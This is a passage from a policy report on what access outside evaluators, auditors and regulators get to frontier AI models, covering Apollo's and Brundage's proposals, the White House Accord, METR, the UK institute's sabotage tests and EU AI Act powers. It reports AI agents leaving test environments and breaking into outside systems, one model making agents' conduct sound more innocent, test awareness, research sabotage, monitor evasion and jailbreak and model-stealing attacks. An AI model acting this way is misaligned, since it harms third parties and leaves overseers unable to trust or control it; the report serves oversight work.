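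Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it would use the access it asks for. But it proposes a test that does not depend on how anyone defines the state of the art. If the developer's own evaluators used a kind of access, outside evaluators should get something functionally equivalent, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Anthropic's staff suppressed test awareness inside Mythos Preview and used the results as evidence about its safety. Under Apollo's rule, an outside evaluator could have repeated that experiment through an interface that applied the same suppression, without holding the weights. According to Apollo, the Code already lists activations and gradients among the things in-house evaluators should have where appropriate. The Code is vaguer about outside evaluators.

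Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access carries security risks and takes up developers' staff time. They think developers can manage both problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, document rooms and a dedicated liaison.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

An evaluator with full AL3 access could still know little about the company. It might examine every weight of the model it was given without learning that the company was running a more capable one internally or overruling its safety staff. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to study one component and draw a conclusion about the whole. They want auditors to cover a developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and software, and to include models that the company uses only internally.

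They name four kinds of risk for an audit to examine: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and wider social effects such as dependence on AI. For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor might need to interview staff and see model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and minutes of decisions. Many of these sources would also help an auditor look for the hidden loyalties discussed above.

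The proposal grades audits by *AI Assurance Level*, or AAL. An AAL describes how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions.

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
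- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. AAL is therefore a better guide than AL to the problem raised at the end of the first section, that an auditor working through an interface cannot be sure the model behind it is the one the public uses. Deeper access to the interface does not remove that doubt. To rule out a substitution, the auditor would need to verify which model is running, and there are no reliable methods for doing so, which is one reason to accept the paper's claim that AAL-4 is out of reach for now.

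An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Periodic reviews would cover slow-moving matters such as governance, and automated monitoring the rest.

Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or AVERI, organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing and would probably benefit if companies adopted it. The comparison with other industries is still fair, because companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. AI developers have not explained why their secrets would be too sensitive for any such arrangement.

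### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess it. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

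The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of its board committee. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

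The order of these deadlines is awkward because companies must hire an auditor a month before they have to finish writing the standards it would audit against. Unless the auditor brings its own standard, it will be checking whether a company follows rules the company has just written for itself.

Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the December commitments mention access to weights, activations or fine-tuning. Much of the auditor's work of assessing a company's controls wouldn't require it. METR's attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI are probably the closest precedent for this work so far. But some controls, such as OpenAI's probes and Anthropic's activation monitors, read the model's activations. An auditor could test these controls as a whole by having an agent misbehave and seeing whether an alarm goes off. The auditor would also need the activations to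 find out why a probe missed something, or whether it would miss a new kind of misbehaviour. A company that agreed to the audit could refuse to provide them without breaking any published term.

The accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about qualifications could bring it business. But her objection is easy to verify from the commitments, which a company could satisfy by hiring almost anyone.

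Brundage and colleagues suggest remedies for most of these problems. They would standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and require a cooling-off period before people move between a developer and an auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could still adopt some of these ideas.

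### Money, tokens and permission

In most industries the company under audit pays the auditor, who may then be reluctant to risk losing a client. METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem by accepting no compensation for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donations pay for most of its work, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. However, it uses large numbers of free tokens that developers normally charge for.

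METR estimated that its investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of tokens, at OpenAI's expense. METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to pay for the tokens itself, but only the developer could sell it access to an unreleased model. A developer might not invite METR back after a harsh report, however METR raised its money.

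METR depends on invitations from developers for most of its evaluations. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists since March 2023, it carried out 12 in partnership with developers. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone can download, so METR needed no permission to study them and could publish whatever it liked.

Non-disclosure terms limit evaluators more directly. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and, later, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to approve both reports. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It says the public should not treat such an evaluation as "robust formal oversight", but it supports the arrangement as a way to try out methods without the friction of a formal relationship.

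A developer can reasonably ask to review a report, because evaluators who hold trade secrets may reveal one by accident, and a company that feared this would share less. But the right to remove secrets would be enough. If the developer can also block the report's conclusions, readers can't be sure that a published series of mostly reassuring reports is complete. METR's statement that it has never had to change a conclusion for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5 is useful evidence about those two reports, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR wanted to tell the public that a model was too dangerous to release.

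OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach less access than METR had proposed. Shortly after the breach, METR proposed that investigators be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI initially planned two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice. They could not run the main model, and they had so little time that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although it had played a minor part in the incident. METR noticed that its analysis sometimes made the agents' conduct sound more innocent than it was.

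An evaluator's access also depends on whether the company's staff are willing to talk to it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with the evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

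The public record does not settle which account is right. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality rules, and people can break them while doing their jobs. But OpenAI's remaining staff may now be less sure what they can tell an evaluator, and evaluators learn little from questionnaires and interviews if the people answering are afraid to say too much. OpenAI did not stop cooperating with METR altogether. Thirteen days after the announcement, METR published the vulnerabilities that its employee and Redwood's had found in OpenAI's monitoring.

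## What governments obtain by agreement and what the EU can demand

Most government testers depend on developers' cooperation, as METR does. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test closed-weight models by agreement, and their published tests consist of sending a model prompts and tasks. The European Commission, however, can demand access to a model, including its weights, and fine a company that refuses. It has had this power since August 2, 2026, but there is no public sign that it has used it.

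### What the UK institute could and could not see

Souly and colleagues at the UK institute tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. A second AI played the user and made up the results of the model's actions. Some tasks gave the model a possible motive to do the work badly, such as a request to help train its own successor to be less protective of itself.

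The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but those that people reviewed were all false alarms. However, the researchers warn that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident nobody will catch it.

The researchers' access affected how much they learned about the models' awareness of being tested. When the models reasoned before acting, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%, and GPT-5 in none. But the researchers could read the full chain of thought only for the Anthropic models, and GPT-5 also wrote little while using its tools, so its result doesn't show that it was less aware of being tested than the others.

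The institute also had to reconstruct what a developer already has. To make the scenarios resemble real work at Anthropic, the researchers intercepted the requests that the company's coding tool, Claude Code, sends to its servers, and used them to build an imitation of the tool. They used records of their own colleagues working with Claude Code as examples of real use. The imitation was convincing on ordinary coding tasks. Given a real transcript and a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, partly because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Anthropic's staff could have compared the scenarios with the company's own internal sessions.

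The institute's cyber tests in December 2026 depended on a different kind of special access, to models with their safeguards off. With the safeguards on, a refusal could have hidden what the models were able to do. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

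Reading the models' activations would not have made the institute's cyber result much more convincing, because a successful break-in proves that the model can carry one out. Internal access would have helped the sabotage study more. Anthropic could suppress Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested and see whether it behaved worse, but Souly and colleagues had no comparable access to any of their four models.

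No government body appears to have published a test of a closed-weight model that used its activations, gradients or weights, though some may have run such tests privately. Lack of skill is probably not the main obstacle for the UK institute, since its staff helped run the earlier sandbagging game, in which testers used probes and fine-tuning.

### Testing agreements and an unpublished American framework

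The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement included no specific commitment to provide access to weights or activations.

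President Trump broadened the approach with an executive order in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Thirty days would be several times longer than Apollo Research and the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. But 30 days is the maximum, so a company could follow the order and give the government much less time.

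The administration finished the framework on August 1 and has not published it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the administration to release it. They argue that secrecy favours the largest companies because they know the rules and their competitors have to guess. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

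The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to answer them, and questions about weapons could be dangerous in themselves. Neither reason applies to the terms of access, so the government could say whether testers receive a model without safeguards, its full chain of thought or its activations. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether 30 days of access means a month with an ordinary interface or something closer to what the developer's staff have.

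### Blocking a model without looking inside it

In June 2026, the US government also showed that it could stop people from using a model. The Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to withdraw two of its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic did so on June 12. The department used export controls, which are rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that the withdrawal affected users in Europe and elsewhere. Lawfare reports that access returned on July 1.

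The power to decide who may use a model is separate from the ability to test it or inspect its internals. The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to withdraw a model without testing it, and an evaluator with full access to the weights could still have no authority to delay its release. The June order gave no one outside Anthropic access to the activations, and it reduced outside access for a few weeks because people who had been able to test the models with prompts no longer could.

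The power to block a model can still help a government get other kinds of access, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best products has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" test. This is partly why Lawfare's article describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

How far the government controls access is disputed. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the White House would have to approve the companies allowed to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for cybersecurity. A White House official denied this, saying the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and participation is voluntary. Even if accurate, CNBC's report concerns which customers receive a model. The later White House Accord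 added outside auditors but, as the previous section explained, no published right to inspect model internals.

The table separates the three powers. The EU entries describe what the Commission may do, which the rest of this section covers.

| Government body | Test a model | Decide who may use it | Inspect its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | No | No published case |
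| US government | By agreement, on unpublished terms | Yes, and it did so in June 2026 | No published case |
| European Commission | Can require access | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market | Can require access |

### From a request for documents to a request for weights

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, and normally begins by requesting documents. Under Article 91, it can require a provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check whether it is obeying the law. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making the request. At this stage, the Commission can obtain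 outside-the-box access, such as internal test results, but not the model itself.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the EU's member states. The Office can do this to check whether the company is complying with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough, or to investigate *systemic risks*. These are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as major cyberattacks or loss of human control.

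The AI Office may investigate systemic risk after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Article 92 allows an investigation "in particular following" an alert, which suggests that the AI Office could also act without one, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents an alert as the trigger. In such an investigation, the AI Office could demand access to a dangerous model without first showing that the company's documents were inadequate.

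For either purpose, Article 92 lets the Commission request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the details. The Commission has to specify what it wants and by when, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Article 2 of the regulation lists the kinds of access the Commission may request.

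| Access the Commission may request | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| An interface | Send prompts and read the answers |
| Source code | See how the software around the model works and which calculations the model performs |
| Model weights | Train probes, search with gradients and fine-tune the model |
| The state of the system during an interaction, with the ability to change it | Probably read and alter activations |
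| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Check which model is running, and with which filters and instructions |
| Every level of access that employees have | Use the developer's own tools for research and testing |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the regulation does not define these terms. "System state" could cover activations, or only things like the conversation history and the files an agent is using. The list does not include fine-tuning, but it is not exhaustive, and a company whose employees can fine-tune a model would struggle to argue that the Commission's evaluators may not.

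The provision on employees resembles Apollo Research's proposal that outside evaluators should get the functional equivalent of what in-house evaluators use. The provision would save the Commission a lot of work, because its evaluators could repeat the developer's experiments instead of inventing methods for an unfamiliar model. It would be less useful when employees lack access, as OpenAI said its researchers lacked access to the main model in the Hugging Face breach. For such a model, the Commission would have to rely on the wording that access is "not limited to" what employees have.

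Access to the hosting infrastructure would help evaluators confirm that they are testing the model the public uses, because they could check which weight files the servers load when a customer sends a prompt. A company that controls every machine and may know when the evaluators are coming could still deceive them, but it would find it harder to substitute a different model.

The Commission can also set minimum speeds for access. The three million prompts in the earlier rare-trigger example would take about 208 days to send through an interface that accepts ten a minute, but just over two days through one that accepts 1,000. A company that provided the slow interface would technically have given access, but the regulation forbids constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

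A company could still challenge the Commission's right to weights on legal grounds, because implementing regulations cannot create powers that the underlying law does not provide, and Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The Commission could reply that weights fall under "further appropriate technical means", and that evaluating a neural network from its source code alone would make little sense. The provision probably did not surprise developers, since the Commission's consultation draft already listed weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes.

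It is also unclear whether "access to model weights" includes the right to take away a copy. An evaluator could run probes and fine-tuning on the developer's machines, and a company would probably offer that first. Under the regulation, the Commission sets such conditions in each decision, so it could accept de facto white-box access or insist on more.

### Switching off the company's logs

The regulation also lets the Commission require a company to disable logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable.

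A developer normally records what people send to its models. If it did this during an official evaluation, its staff could see which prompts the evaluators used and which failures they were looking for. They could then train the next version to pass those tests without fixing the underlying fault. They might also work out what the Commission suspected and prepare a defence before the evaluation ended.

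But companies also use logs to protect their models. Without a record of access, a developer might not notice if someone stole an evaluator's password and began copying weights, or misused a version without safeguards. The Commission appears to have narrowed this power slightly. The draft would have let it require companies to "disable and remove" logging measures, while the final text mentions only disabling them. To switch the logs off safely, the Commission would need its own record of what its evaluators did and someone to monitor that record for signs of theft.

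### Choosing the experts and binding them to secrecy

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. Under its regulation, it can publish a call for applications and keep a standing list of suitable people, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or hire experts through public procurement.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, during at least the previous 12 months. The expert must file a declaration of interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

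These rules could make it harder to use some of the most experienced evaluators, because until now people have mostly learned to test closed frontier models by working for a developer or by invitation from one. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own small team. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and Apollo Research has run a joint project with OpenAI. The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so they need not disqualify anyone.

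The company can object to an expert but cannot choose or veto one. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if the expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to protect confidential information.

The Commission must check experts' security arrangements before it appoints them. Experts are also bound by the AI Act's confidentiality rules and the duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties, so the public might learn very little about what they saw inside a model. But whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, the Commission can overrule a company's confidentiality claim in proceedings that could lead to a fine, if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must give the company at least a week to object.

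### The price of refusing

Under Article 101 of the Act, a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 also applies the 3% ceiling to companies that refuse information or access, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for them.

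Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft regulation had set a minimum of 14 days. The company can also see the documents behind the findings, with confidential parts removed. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. A request for information or for access to the model restarts that period, up to an overall limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

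A rich company might prefer even a large fine to handing over its weights, but the Commission has other powers. Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage. These powers would put pressure on a company that earns money from the model in Europe, but much less on one that uses the model only for its own research.

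### What the Code of Practice requires of companies

The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so the Commission does not have to inspect every model itself. The Code of Practice explains how providers can meet this duty. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

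Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter, model evaluation teams should have access, as appropriate, to the model's activations, gradients and chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have relevant information, such as training data and earlier test results, and enough time, staff and computing power. The Code treats 20 business days as a reasonable indication of enough time for most evaluations. The model access it describes is much closer to white-box access than anything in the published accounts of METR's or the UK institute's work on closed models.

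Appendix 3.5 says that qualified independent evaluators should also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early enough and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Companies can argue about how much of the internal team's access an outsider needs, because "as appropriate" could mean gradients for one evaluation and an ordinary interface for another.

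The AI Office has been working on a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, evaluators should know the relevant subject and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Workshop participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence.

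Strict criteria would make outside evaluations more credible, but they could also make the second exception easier to use, because a developer can more plausibly report that it found nobody available if few organisations qualify. The AI Office would then have to choose between less independent evaluators and fewer outside evaluations, at least until more organisations have the necessary skills.

### How far the Commission has gone

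On September 1, 2026, the Commission announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), citing Euractiv, reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies and the security questions to a smaller group of leading developers. The security questions covered protection against theft, the access that developers give outside evaluators, and what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations. The answers could be the fullest record yet of who has what access to the models, but the Commission has not published them.

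OpenAI and Anthropic have received particular attention because their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet gone beyond Article 91 in these two cases, the most prominent so far.

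A formal investigation would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but it would not automatically lead to an inspection of either company's models. The Commission can already demand access before it opens that procedure, and it could complete an investigation using documents alone. Internal access depends on whether the Commission finds the companies' answers inadequate or decides to investigate systemic risk.

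A regulator that relies on companies' documents can miss failures they don't report. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required under the Act about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The AI Office has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help it learn about problems that companies don't disclose.

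### Enough people to use the access

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, out of over 140 in the whole office. She said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

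These numbers don't show how many staff could run a gradient search or fine-tune a frontier model. Cybersecurity experts could judge whether a company's test environment was secure, which is probably the most urgent issue in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but they might not know how to check a deception probe. The Commission has also appointed Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, and it can bring in members of the Scientific Panel. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor models.

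Equipment is less of an obstacle, because the Commission can demand access to the infrastructure that already runs the model and does not need a large data centre of its own. An inspection would still be difficult, because the tools for reading activations are unreliable and fine-tuning can take a long time. A small team would do better to request specific tests, such as rerunning one of the developer's experiments with different settings or fine-tuning a model to see whether an ability returns, than to request all the weights and look for something suspicious.

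Soares quotes two people who think the Commission should do more with its powers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, says requests for information are not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the law, believes the AI Office can already obtain and evaluate models but needs political backing, money and expertise.

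### Models that a company has not released

The companies' strongest legal argument may be that some of their models fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Commission can act on what the two companies' agents did during tests.

The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. On this view, a company that eventually sells a model must also address the risks it created while developing it. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

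The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach real systems, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data about how a system performs, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meant its agents to attack outsiders. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how the AI Office may use its powers on a model that is still being tested. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market.

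The Commission's argument is stronger for an early version of a model that the company later sells in Europe than for a model that never leaves the company, as might happen with one like Anthropic's Model 2. If the companies' reading is right, the Commission could demand the weights of a model that millions of Europeans already use but might have to wait for a stronger one to be released before examining it. An American order that kept a model out of Europe could create the same problem, because the developer could say it had never put the model on the European market.

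## What independent researchers can inspect

Academics and non-profit staff who have no contract with a developer can study AI models in two ways. They can download an open-weight model, which gives them full white-box access to a model several months behind the best. Or they can use a closed model through the interface its developer sells to the public, which lets them test the strongest public models but see very little of the models' internals.

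### What the companies' interfaces expose

The commercial services behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are almost entirely black-box. NDIF, an American research facility, describes them as black-box only, but some also return token probabilities (the probability of each possible next word or part of a word) or let customers fine-tune a model. The companies change these features often. In 2025 their documentation listed the following features for ordinary customers.

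| Company | Token probabilities | Fine-tuning | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For the 20 likeliest tokens, but not for reasoning models such as o3 | Several models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Summaries |
| Anthropic | None | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud service | Full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, summaries for Claude 4 models |
| Google | Some Gemini models, through its cloud service | Some Gemini models, through its cloud service | Summaries |

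OpenAI and Anthropic both exposed less of some newer models than of older ones. Competition is one likely reason, because a rival can train on a full chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider could also use token probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture.

The method relies on a model's last step, which multiplies a list of d activations by a table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If d is 2, every list of scores is a mixture of the same two columns of weights, however many tokens the vocabulary contains, so any later list can be written as a combination of two different lists already collected. For a real model, researchers collect lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number they needed is d. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method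 on OpenAI's models and recovered essentially the whole last layer of two small ones for under $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have programmes for researchers. OpenAI's offered up to $1,000 of free use, and the other two companies gave out similar credits, but researchers with free credits normally see the same outputs as paying customers.

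A company can also withdraw a model that researchers are still studying. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that featured in about a hundred academic papers. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available through its researcher programme. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, so other groups can repeat an experiment on it years later.

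### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta tried to give researchers the weights of a model without releasing them to the public. The model, LLaMA, came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta considered applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and company laboratories case by case, and its licence banned commercial use.

About a week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which let users download them directly from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the ones people already had.

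Vetting the applicants could not have made such a release secure for long. If Meta had sent the files to 1,000 people, each with a 99.9% chance of keeping them safe, the chance that none of them leaked the files would have been about 37% (0.999^1000).

Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. A Stanford group fine-tuned that version to follow instructions for less than $600 and called the result Alpaca. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk of misuse. Meta nevertheless let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, in July, and allowed commercial use by all but the largest companies.

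Safety researchers also benefited. Another university group fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Vicuna. For *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) ran a gradient search on Vicuna to find strings of text that worked as attacks. The strings also worked on closed models, up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the attacks worked better on OpenAI's models. If so, how well an open model stands in for a closed one depends partly on how the two are related.

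LLaMA was too weak for its leak to show what would happen if a frontier model leaked. Meta has since become more cautious. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through an interface. Meta now also has an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, but it is well behind the best models.

### The best open-weight models in late 2026

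Three companies have released the weights of very large models since October. France's Mistral released Large 4 in late October, after a public preview and three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). It has a trillion weights and uses 49 billion at a time, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses about 104 billion at a time. Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, on December 1.

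Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the test. In an analysis from May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Its later estimates are about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

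Public tests probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show a similar pattern. A developer can train towards a public test, deliberately or not.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
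|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE, private | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
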